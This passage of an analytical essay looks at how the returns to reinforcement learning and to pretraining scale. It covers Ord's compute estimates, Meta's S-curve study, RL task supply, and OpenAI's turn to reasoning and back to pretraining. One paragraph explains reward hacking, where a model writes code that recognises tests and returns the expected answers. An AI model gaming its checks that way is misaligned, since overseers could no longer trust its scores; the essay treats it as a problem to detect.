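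Ord's best guess is that the missing information shows up as a lack of breadth. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, while RL improves it mainly on the tasks the lab chose. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, where they trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, with RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. The Qwen model's success rate on a planning puzzle it had not been trained on rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. So gains from RL can carry over to other subjects, but a lab can't count on this as it can with pretraining.

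Another problem, raised by a reader of Ord's work, is that a constant disadvantage, however large, doesn't make the gains from RL shrink faster. If RL needs 40,000 times as much compute to teach the same thing, its curve moves to the right on a logarithmic compute axis but keeps the same slope. The curve gets flatter only if attempts become less informative as training goes on.

Later training steps can use more compute than earlier ones, because attempts tend to get longer. While DeepSeek was training R1, the average attempt grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. When length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. Ord accepted the objection and estimated that longer attempts might halve the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.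 That would be a substantial handicap, but far smaller than the ratio of 40,000 suggests.

### The exchange rate in OpenAI's charts

Ord's other argument uses benchmark results. In OpenAI's o1 charts, a tenfold increase in RL compute added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in test-time compute. A chart from the o3 launch extends the RL curve. Accuracy on a version of the AIME mathematics exam rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, an average of 15.5 points per increase. Ord concludes that it takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the benefit of 100 times as much test-time compute.

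To compare RL with pretraining, he adds an estimate that 100 times as much training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much test-time compute. The chain is then:

100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× test-time compute ≈ 1,000,000× RL

Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, so a lab would need a millionfold increase in RL compute to get an improvement similar to that of one generation. Early increases were still worthwhile because RL started so small that they added little to total compute. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large.

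Ord believed that xAI had used as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining with Grok 4, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He forecast that another tenfold increase in RL compute might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that scaling RL would then no longer be cheap.

The charts are weak evidence for this because they cover one company and one kind of mathematics exam, and OpenAI removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. Ord also observes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two other benchmarks, as his exchange rate predicts if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute. But OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't confirm the rate.

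Small errors in the slopes also change the result enormously. Ord's chain implies that RL needs three factors of ten for every one in pretraining. The reader who raised the point about slopes guessed that the true number was between 1.5 and 2. Then 100 times as much pretraining would be worth 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL, which is still a poor rate but 100 to 1,000 times better than Ord's.

Another reader objected that thinking time and RL are not interchangeable, because a model stops improving after a certain amount of thinking and RL raises the level at which it stops. The reader argued that GPT-4 could not match GPT-5 however long it ran. Ord replied that this was largely his point, because RL then helps mainly by making longer, more expensive thinking useful.

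Vladimir Nesov questioned whether RL and pretraining should be compared on the same skills. Some skills hardly appear in natural text, and a model can learn them only by practising. Suppose a lab with 10²⁸ FLOP should give RL 5% of its compute if it only wants skills that both stages can teach. Nesov thinks it might still give RL 70%, because the skills that only RL can teach could be worth more than a slight improvement in the others. He also expects natural text to run out at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, whereas labs can keep making new RL tasks. If he is right, labs wouldn't move compute back to pretraining just because RL improves the shared skills less per FLOP.

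### An S-shaped curve

A week before Ord made his forecast, researchers at Meta and several universities had published much better data. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times. They tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted this curve:

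R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the share the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half and correctly predicted the second. The fit had a ceiling of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours, which gives these returns:

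| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of eventual gain | Added by the last doubling | Cost of each percentage point (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | – | – |
| 10,000 | 46% | 25 points | 200 |
| 20,000 | 74% | 27 points | 370 |
| 40,000 | 90% | 16 points | 1,200 |
| 80,000 | 97% | 7 points | 6,000 |

The compute needed for each further point rises about thirtyfold from the start of the table to the end. A tenfold increase beyond 100,000 GPU-hours would add only about 2% of the eventual gain. These returns shrink faster than those Ord read from OpenAI's charts, where every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points.

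However, the curve comes from one model trained on one set of problems, and a frontier lab can change both. The run was also small by frontier standards: even if its chips had worked at a third of their peak speed, it would have used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.5% of GPT-4's training compute. The curve is good evidence of how gains shrink during a single RL run, but weak evidence of when RL in general will stop producing them.

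### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri and colleagues separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help a model reach it sooner. Most of the technical choices they tested, such as how to average the scores within a batch, mainly affected speed. A few raised the ceiling by more than the margin of error of about 0.02:

- Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe.
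- Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to make half of its gain.
- Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, raised it from 0.610 to 0.710. Scout overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

The result for Scout matters most here because it means a better base model can achieve more than a great deal of extra RL on the old one. Shen and colleagues similarly found that pretraining loss in their chess models predicted a model's score after a lot of RL better than it predicted the score before RL, so the quality of the base model became more important as RL increased.

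*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) oversimplifies when it interprets such results to mean that the training data sets the ceiling and the training method sets the speed, since the change in arithmetic had nothing to do with data. But data clearly matters. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how many attempts a model should make at each problem. The best number rose with the compute budget and then stopped rising. In one series of runs, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when they tried as many as 2,048. They argue that this is to be expected when the model and the problems stay the same, just as a larger pretrained model needs more text to be worth training.

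### Whether early results reveal the ceiling

An S-shaped curve looks almost straight in the middle, so a lab may not foresee that its gains will level off. Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley tested this by fitting both an S-shaped curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. Both fitted very well. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and some coding problems levelled off. The runs had the same base model and shared most of their problems, yet nobody could have predicted from the first 200 steps which would flatten. Predictions were also much less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

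*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers more model sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the failure rate fell as a power law in RL compute. Larger models improved faster, but this advantage levelled off among the largest ones.

Results from outside language models suggest caution about any general law. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two video games. They could predict performance at up to 100 times as much compute only after replacing the average game score with a rating based on how often one network outscored another. Whether gains appear to be shrinking therefore depends partly on how a lab measures them. The overall trend in one game also hid uneven progress, and the researchers argue against expecting a scaling law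 for every kind of RL task.

### The supply of training tasks

If new tasks can raise the ceiling, the supply of tasks limits how long RL can keep improving models. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but Kourabi and Patel report that people have to build most RL tasks from scratch. Each task needs a goal, a reliable way to score the result, and an environment, which is the software the model works in.

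The SWE-rebench project made coding tasks automatically, starting with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. For each promising change, a language model worked out how to install the software, and the pipeline ran the project's tests with and without the change. A task was valid only if at least one test failed before the change, every such test passed afterwards, and the change broke nothing else. After this filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the starting number. DeepSeek used a similar number of coding tasks, 24,667, to train V3.2.

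Tasks that involve using a website are slower to produce. Developers build a copy of a site such as DoorDash for about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, which is little compared with what labs spend on compute, and a lab can reuse them for later models. Time and quality therefore probably limit the supply more than money does. More than 35 companies were selling reinforcement learning environments by January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees.

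More training environments help, but with diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that a model's average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with about 2,000. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. *SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that researchers should now focus on scaling environments instead of improving algorithms.

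Labs can also make old tasks harder. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a way to automate this by adding steps that depend on one another. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 87% to 29%. By the formula above, a right-or-wrong score on such a task carries about 0.86 bits instead of 0.57, so the model can learn more from each attempt. Part of that benefit disappears if the attempts also get longer. Still, a model that has mastered its training tasks may be able to improve further through RL.

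### Slow attempts and gamed scores

Harder tasks usually take longer, and adding chips only partly solves this. If each set of attempts took 93 minutes, the median time for a software-engineering attempt at Microsoft AI, a lab that waited for a full set before each update could make about 15 updates a day. At that pace, the 7,400 updates in the 100,000-GPU-hour run would take about 16 months.

Labs avoid most of the waiting by having some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips for generation and 16 for updates. The model then finishes some attempts with newer parameters than it started with, which can make training less stable if the two versions differ too much. Cutting off long attempts also causes problems. When 10% to 15% of attempts hit the length limit, the model's performance typically got worse and did not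 recover without intervention.

A model may also learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a coding task counts as solved when its tests pass. A model can fix the program, or it can write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If 2% of its attempts are real solutions and 5% are tricks, more than two thirds of the rewarded attempts reinforce cheating, and the score keeps rising without the model getting better at fixing programs.

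Held-out problems don't reveal reward hacking if the same grader scores them, so a published RL curve can overstate the real gain. A lab can write stricter tests or have people inspect the results, but both make each task more expensive. Reward hacking could therefore make RL's returns fall sooner than the S-shaped curves predict, particularly on long tasks whose results are hard to check.

### The forecast and the models of 2026

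No leading lab has published enough about its 2026 flagship models to show whether it made the further tenfold increase in RL that Ord had in mind. Outside estimates suggest that he underestimated how far some labs could still scale RL with relatively little extra compute. He thought Google was probably close to spending as much compute on RL as on pretraining, but Kourabi and Patel estimate that RL for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining. They believe the share for Gemini 3 was larger but still small compared with other labs'. They put the Chinese lab Qwen at around 5%, and a lab at that level could increase RL tenfold with about 43% more total compute.

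Meta was also still finding RL worthwhile. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success rate on its training tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, whether it had one attempt at each task or sixteen, and that accuracy on held-out tasks rose smoothly too. On a logarithmic trend, each additional step adds less, but performance was still improving. In August, Meta "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and used a wider range of environments for its next version, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Meta was catching up with its rivals, so it may have had easier gains available than they did.

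Muse Spark also complicates the claim that RL improves models mainly through longer answers. Meta penalised the model for long thinking during RL. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. RL can therefore reduce the tokens needed for each answer as well as make longer answers useful.

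Anthropic's models are a harder test because the company was already at the frontier. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost the same pretraining loss. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that gain nearly doubles the length of task the model can complete. Some of it may have come from post-training other than RL. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL. Under that limit, a model family that already used 10²⁵ FLOP for RL could not make another tenfold increase. If such models improved without a better base model, the gains probably came more from better tasks and methods than from a huge increase in RL compute.

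Ord's narrow claim holds up fairly well. Once RL takes up a large part of training, multiplying it again takes a lot more compute, and nothing in 2026 contradicts that. His forecast poorly predicted how much further RL could improve the models, because it held tasks and methods roughly constant while labs were improving both. Ord told readers that he expected compute to contribute less to progress, and that one of his sentences about RL nearing its limit had sounded stronger than he intended.

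The measured curves moderately support the allocation explanation. They show why a lab could reasonably concentrate on RL while gains took little compute, and then want a better base model, even if the returns to pretraining hadn't changed. They don't show what those returns were in 2024 and 2025, because none of these experiments trained a larger base model.

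## Where researchers and management attention went in 2024 and 2025

Several OpenAI researchers, who knew how the company's larger runs had turned out, have described when and why it took up reasoning, who argued for it and what happened to pretraining in the meantime. Outsiders can't learn this from compute estimates or benchmark scores. The record for the other labs is thinner and consists mostly of press reports and analysts' estimates.

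### How OpenAI took up reasoning

McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI was starting to experiment with test-time compute in 2020, when it had just trained GPT-3, and began developing reasoning in earnest in 2021, after the founders of Anthropic had left. He explained that most text contains the conclusions people reached but not the thinking that led to them, so a model that learns only from text sees few examples of thinking. It would have to learn for itself how to guide a chain of thought.

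OpenAI could have had this motive even if pretraining was going well. In 2020, according to McGrew, the same researchers thought scaling pretraining from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was "absolutely critical", and the company worked on both.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4's release, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made his team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 before moving to Cursor, describes the evidence in an interview for Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025). After researchers ran RL on a fairly small model, it wrote unusually accurate reasoning and got mathematics scores that would otherwise have required "a bunch more pre-training". These early models were small, so they were not much better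 than existing ones, but OpenAI kept adding resources. By early 2024, Nair thought the recipe clearly worked.

OpenAI's researchers therefore compared the two uses of compute as early as 2023 and found RL more efficient, at least for mathematics. This is the most direct testimony for the allocation explanation, although Nair gave no figures and was speaking more than two years later.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview for Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that OpenAI had bet on reasoning "more than two years ago", or before late November 2023, and that the bet was very unpopular. Pretraining and post-training both seemed to be going well, so people asked why the company should invest in anything else. He repeated this in June 2026 in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), adding that it took "a lot of steering"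 to persuade the whole company. He gave much of the credit to Pachocki and to Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who was then chief scientist.

The number of people contributing to OpenAI's reasoning models grew three- to sixfold between o1's announcement in September 2024 and o3's release in April 2025. Nair said that 50 to 100 people contributed to o1 and that the team had about 300 people when o3 became a product. The second figure includes people who worked on areas such as safety, and it is approximate because he had lost track. According to a description of his interview, the team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, but the dozen were only the people in OpenAI's video about o1.

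Chen puts OpenAI's research staff at about 500. Three hundred contributors would be 60% of that, but the share of researchers who worked mainly on reasoning was presumably lower, because some contributors probably worked outside the research organisation or spent only part of their time on reasoning. Nobody has published a comparable figure for pretraining.

### Changes at the top

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist. McGrew left in September, and Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, left in December. Chen became chief research officer in March 2025. He had made his career outside pretraining. According to a biography published by the chip designer Arm, he had led the teams that created the image generator DALL-E, developed the coding model Codex and gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images.

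Replacing Sutskever with Pachocki kept OpenAI on the same course. Sutskever was one of the main backers of reasoning, and Nair traces their shared conviction about RL back to 2017, when OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota. The record therefore doesn't support reading these changes as the defeat of a pretraining faction. OpenAI also lost people who worked on reasoning. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on the project that became o1 since its early days as Q*, announced his departure on 5 January 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026).

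OpenAI's process for dividing compute shows more clearly how priorities turned into resources. Every one to two months, Chen and Pachocki review a spreadsheet of about 300 research projects and rank them to allocate compute, partly to make clear which projects come first. Chen also told Core Memory that exploratory research gets more compute than training the finished model, which fits Epoch AI's estimates for 2024. A project that they rank lower therefore loses compute as well as attention. By the time Chen described this process, both men were heavily committed to reasoning.

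Pretraining research continued. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as a new pretrained base containing "maybe two years' worth of research", as quoted in CoRecursive's *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*. That research would have started around 2024, when the reasoning team was expanding. OpenAI evidently had some people working on better pretraining throughout, even though its main products kept using base models with about GPT-4's loss.

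McGrew expected every lab to focus on reasoning in 2025. He saw pretraining's main role that year as testing better model architectures, which could make inference cheaper or let a model use longer inputs. Each new architecture had to be pretrained from scratch and then put through the reasoning training again. A lab with these priorities would train new base models without necessarily making them larger.

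### What Chen said about pretraining

A few days after Google released Gemini 3, Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had been "supercharging" its pretraining for the last half year. He said that he and Pachocki had been "building that muscle", which included assembling what he called a superstar team and making sure that no important part of pretraining was neglected. As a result, he said, OpenAI could easily compete with Gemini 3 on pretraining and already had internal models that performed as well.

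Half a year before late November is May or June 2025, three or four months after the release of GPT-4.5, before GPT-5 and well before Gemini 3. OpenAI had therefore already decided that pretraining needed more attention by the time Google's success showed this publicly.

Chen's wording implies that the muscle had been weaker than he wanted. A shift of attention could have weakened it. He explained that building a large model depends on many small engineering gains, such as making the code on each chip a little faster and keeping the arithmetic accurate. A lab that lacks those skills can't use as many GPUs. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. Nair spent about a year at OpenAI studying how the settings for RL should change as a run gets bigger, and told Latent Space that the resulting graphs were "just sitting in my head". Pretraining depends on the same kind of knowledge. A lab can move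 chips back to pretraining in a day, but if the people who knew how to set up a large run have left or spent two years on something else, it may need months to recover.

This slightly complicates the allocation explanation. If OpenAI moved its best people to reasoning, its pretraining runs could have got worse, and managers would then have seen poor returns from pretraining that their own decision had helped cause. But a company that had kept a strong pretraining team and watched its runs fail could have said the same thing, because it would also want a stronger team.

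### The reports of pretraining problems

Press reports support the second version. In November 2025, Altman warned staff in an internal memo that Google's progress could create "temporary economic headwinds" and praised Google's recent work, especially in pretraining. The Decoder, summarising an article in The Information, reported that OpenAI focused more on reasoning because it had struggled to make progress in pretraining. Chen's account is nearly the opposite, as he says pretraining was going well when OpenAI made its bet on reasoning.

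The problems reportedly continued during the development of GPT-5, when optimisations stopped working as OpenAI scaled the model up. Labs face this risk because they test most changes on small models. Suppose a change to the training recipe lets a small model reach a given loss with 20% less compute. If the benefit shrinks as models grow, the lab may find out only after it has paid for most of a large run. The run then falls short of the forecast, even if the older recipe would have scaled as expected.

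OpenAI was also working on a model codenamed Shallotpeat, which The Decoder describes as an attempt to fix bugs in pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems.

Bugs and failed optimisations are evidence of poor execution. They support the idea that pretraining hit a limit less than they seem to, because that idea is about how much a larger, well-executed training run would have gained. A lab can fix a bug in months, as OpenAI apparently did, but not a shortage of text or a scaling law. The difference may not have been obvious at the time, though. A manager who had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a disappointing model would have had good reason to put more money into RL instead, whether the cause was a bug or a real limit.

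The best-known disappointment is the project codenamed Orion, which OpenAI eventually released as GPT-4.5. According to CoRecursive, OpenAI started a training run for it in mid-2023 and meant the model to become GPT-5. The run reportedly cost $500 million and produced a model that was only somewhat better, so the company tried again, which brought the total to about $1 billion. These costs and dates are uncertain because CoRecursive is a programming podcast that repeats other people's reporting. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. Both can be right if the released model came from the second attempt. The first would then be the kind of large, shelved run that could be hidden in OpenAI's 2024 research spending.

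The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that Tworek also blames OpenAI's own mistakes for the loss of its lead. He had left because he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he thought OpenAI no longer had room for. His criticism deserves some weight because he helped create the reasoning models and no longer has to defend the company, though people who have just resigned often have complaints.

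### Google's Gemini 3

Google kept investing in pretraining and did not fall behind, which suggests that larger or better pretraining runs could still improve models. Google credited Gemini 3, released in November 2025, to improvements in both pretraining and post-training, and The Information singled out pretraining as the reason the model was so good. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) ranked Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the two best models in the world.

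Google's score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by more than nine points in the eight months between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, enough to nearly quadruple the length of tasks a model can complete. Google went from slightly behind o3 to four points ahead of GPT-5.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Google was still using a smaller share of its compute for post-training than other labs were, so pretraining probably accounted for a good part of the nine points. It probably didn't account for all of them, because Google had also increased its post-training from a very low level.

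However, Google has not said how much compute it used to pretrain Gemini 3. "Improvements in pretraining" could mean a larger run, better data, a better architecture or all three. If Google mostly improved its data and architecture, Gemini 3 is good evidence that pretraining could still produce large gains, but only weak evidence that OpenAI could have gained as much by using its old pretraining methods with more compute. Google also designs its own chips, so it may have been less short of compute than OpenAI and under less pressure to choose between pretraining and RL.

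### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Anthropic spent heavily on RL without giving up on pretraining. Kourabi and Patel describe it as an aggressive buyer of RL environments that had more than a dozen suppliers working for it and was often a new supplier's first customer. To bring prices down, it encouraged a large number of suppliers, and Kourabi and Patel believe it required most of them to build to a common standard. Its pretraining was improving too, since its published losses were apparently falling again by mid-2025. No public account describes Anthropic moving staff away from pretraining as OpenAI did.

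xAI also invested in both stages, and from its founding it hired "AI tutors" of its own instead of relying on outside firms for human-made data. It can have gained from larger pretraining runs, as Kourabi and Patel think, even though Grok 4 did not clearly beat smaller rivals. xAI's models improved a great deal on its own earlier ones, as one would expect of a lab that started late, and this says little about how much a lab already at the frontier would have gained.

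Meta is the clearest case of a lab that changed course after a large run. It announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, and the model never clearly outperformed its competitors. Later that year Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of human-made training data, which had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Some of Scale's staff joined Meta's new superintelligence group, mostly in leadership roles, and others joined its safety and evaluation teams. Chen told Core Memory that Meta also tried to recruit half of his direct reports at OpenAI before it had hired anyone from the company, and that all of them declined.

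Meta had a disappointing run first and changed its priorities afterward, as the limit explanation predicts. But it responded by replacing the people in charge and trying to recruit researchers from rival labs. Meta would have had more reason to do that if it blamed its own methods than if it believed pretraining had reached a limit for every lab.

The evidence from rivals counts fairly strongly against a general limit in 2024 and 2025. Google's gains are the strongest evidence, followed by Anthropic's losses. Nair, who by then worked for a company that builds on other developers' base models, also observed in December 2025 that labs were releasing newly pretrained models that did "much better than before". It is still possible that a limit applied to one recipe and that Google and Anthropic had already found a better one.

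### Sutskever's case for a limit

Sutskever gave the best-known argument for a limit to pretraining in December 2024, when he had left OpenAI and was running his own company. He told the audience at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that pretraining as they knew it would unquestionably end. According to CoRecursive's summary, he reasoned that the supply of compute is growing but the supply of data isn't, because there is only one internet.

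The arithmetic of efficient training shows why this matters. By the Chinchilla study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens that suits a run of C FLOP is:

D = √(C / 0.3)

Ten times the compute therefore needs about 3.2 times the text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 8 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 32 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion |

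Meta used 30 trillion tokens of text for Behemoth. If other labs had about as much, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025, would have used all of it. The next tenfold increase in compute would have required text that nobody had, or repeated and machine-written text in its place. Sutskever's warning was therefore well timed. The shortage had probably not yet affected most models in use, but it was close enough to affect a lab's plans for its next big run.

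He was at OpenAI until May 2024, so if the company did begin a run for Orion in mid-2023, he probably saw the result, though he could not have discussed it publicly. But he had believed in RL for years before that run, and his new company needed investors to believe that the established labs would not win just by building bigger models.

Chen disagreed in his June 2026 interview with Latent Space. He said people have declared pretraining dead many times, always because of some bottleneck, and better engineering or a new research idea has always got past it. He included more careful work on data among the remedies. Sutskever predicted the end of pretraining "as we know it", so both men can claim to have been right if a lab keeps improving its models by finding or making new kinds of data. For the same reason, Gemini 3's success doesn't refute Sutskever's prediction unless Google achieved it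 with much the same data as before.

According to Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Rohan Pandey objected that it was too early to say models trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would disappoint, because labs had not yet finished the data centres needed to train them.

### Which came first

The Decoder's version, in which trouble with pretraining drove OpenAI to reasoning, requires the trouble to have come first. The available dates are:

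| Date | Reasoning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI starts serious work on reasoning | OpenAI is planning GPT-4 |
| Mid-2023 | RLSlow produces its first convincing results | OpenAI reportedly starts a run for Orion |
| Early 2024 | The method is clearly working | – |
| May to September 2024 | OpenAI prepares o1 and announces it in September | OpenAI probably trains GPT-4.5 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3 | Sutskever gives his talk |
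| February 2025 | – | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, with about 300 contributors | – |
| May or June 2025 | – | OpenAI starts to strengthen its pretraining |
| November 2025 | – | Google releases Gemini 3; Altman writes his memo |

OpenAI's work on reasoning came before its trouble with pretraining. That work was already two years old when RLSlow succeeded. A pretraining run that began in mid-2023 would have taken months, so it could not have disappointed anyone by then. The Information also wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining "recently", which is hard to reconcile with a problem that had already changed the company's direction in 2023.

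Chen recalls that pretraining was working so well in 2023 that people saw no need for anything else, but Nair recalls talk that scaling laws were dead. He says such talk comes up every year but felt fairly serious that time. He may have meant people outside OpenAI. OpenAI may also have had an earlier failed run that it has never disclosed.

The later growth of the reasoning effort is harder to interpret. The effort grew three- to sixfold between September 2024 and April 2025, after OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5 and knew how good it was. OpenAI also knew by then how good o1 was. Either result alone would have been reason enough to move more people to reasoning.

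Most of the people giving these accounts have an interest in one version. Chen runs OpenAI's research and was speaking just after a competitor had overtaken it, so he had every reason to present weak pretraining as the result of a bold choice and to promise that it was already fixed. Pachocki's date for RLSlow is more reliable because it appears in an essay about the dangers of AI whose argument doesn't depend on it, though the date helps establish that OpenAI got there first. Altman's praise for Google is credible because he was writing privately and against his company's interest, but the claim that pretraining troubles prompted the move to reasoning may have come from The Information's sources rather than from him. Those sources are anonymous, and people who leak tend to know more about problems in their own part of a company than about how a decision was made several years earlier.

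The dates, the part of the record that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, moderately favour the allocation explanation for why OpenAI took up reasoning. They don't favour either explanation for why it then moved so many people to that work. Disappointment with GPT-4.5 probably contributed to the move, and by the middle of 2025 OpenAI's research leaders had concluded that they also needed to repair their pretraining.

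## The return to pretraining in 2026

If labs had neglected pretraining only because reinforcement learning (RL) was cheaper, returning to it should have improved models at about the old rate. If larger runs had stopped being worthwhile, returning to pretraining should have achieved little unless the labs had found new methods or data. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models built on clearly better base models than those of early 2025, so that year is the closest thing to a test of the two explanations.

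### Which models had new pretraining

Labs measure pretraining loss before RL begins, so a lower loss means that a lab has changed its base model, though the new model didn't necessarily take more compute to train.

OpenAI's losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. They reached GPT-4.5's level with GPT-5.5 and fell well below it with GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's most direct statement about a particular run came from Brockman, who described Spud as a new base. gw dates that remark to about March 2026, close to the February break that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in the trend.

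Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 have the same loss and probably share a base model. Their loss is well below that of the earlier Sonnet models. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each have a slightly lower loss than the model before. These improvements could come from further training of the same base model or from new base models.

The evidence that Mythos came from a larger training run is indirect. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, and some outsiders inferred that it was about five times as large. If Nesov's guess of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Opus models is right, a model five times the size with the same training data would need 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁶ he assumes for Fable 5. This match is weak support because he may have based his estimates on the same prices. A lab can also charge more for a model because it is better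 or because chips are scarce.

Anthropic's capability scores are consistent with a larger training run. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart of these scores, from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the points quite well. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview's training compute was on Anthropic's usual trend while that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 was well below it. The margins of error are large, and dprkay accepts that the pattern could be noise.

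| Models | What the lab has published | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 | Falling losses; Spud described as a new base | Earlier pretraining problems solved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | A loss far below GPT-4.5's | One or more larger runs |
| Mythos Preview, Fable 5 | The same loss, lower than in 2025 | About five times as large as earlier models |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Slightly lower losses | Possibly continued pretraining |

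The table omits Google's Gemini 4 because Google had not published comparable losses by 30 November, when Mowshowitz urged it to. It is therefore well established that OpenAI and Anthropic did new pretraining, and likely that both did larger pretraining, but neither is established for Gemini 4.

### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Its main reason was that RL would soon need a lot of compute. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, including large clusters at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. But Epoch AI warned that good text or RL environments might run short, and it expected any return to the old growth rate to be brief.

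OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute, so outsiders cannot confirm the forecast, but the losses allow a rough check. The loss fell by 0.115 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Better methods usually make training about three times as efficient each year, or about nine times over the roughly two years between the two runs. If that isn't enough to explain the fall, more compute could explain the rest.

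How much more depends on how large a fall a tenfold increase in compute produces. Such an increase produced a fall of 0.034 if GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute, and about 0.08 if GPT-4 had ten times GPT-3.5's.

| Fall in loss per tenfold increase | Total improvement needed, as a multiple of GPT-4.5's compute | Left for compute after a ninefold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | about 2,400 times | about 270 times |
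| 0.08 | about 27 times | about 3 times |

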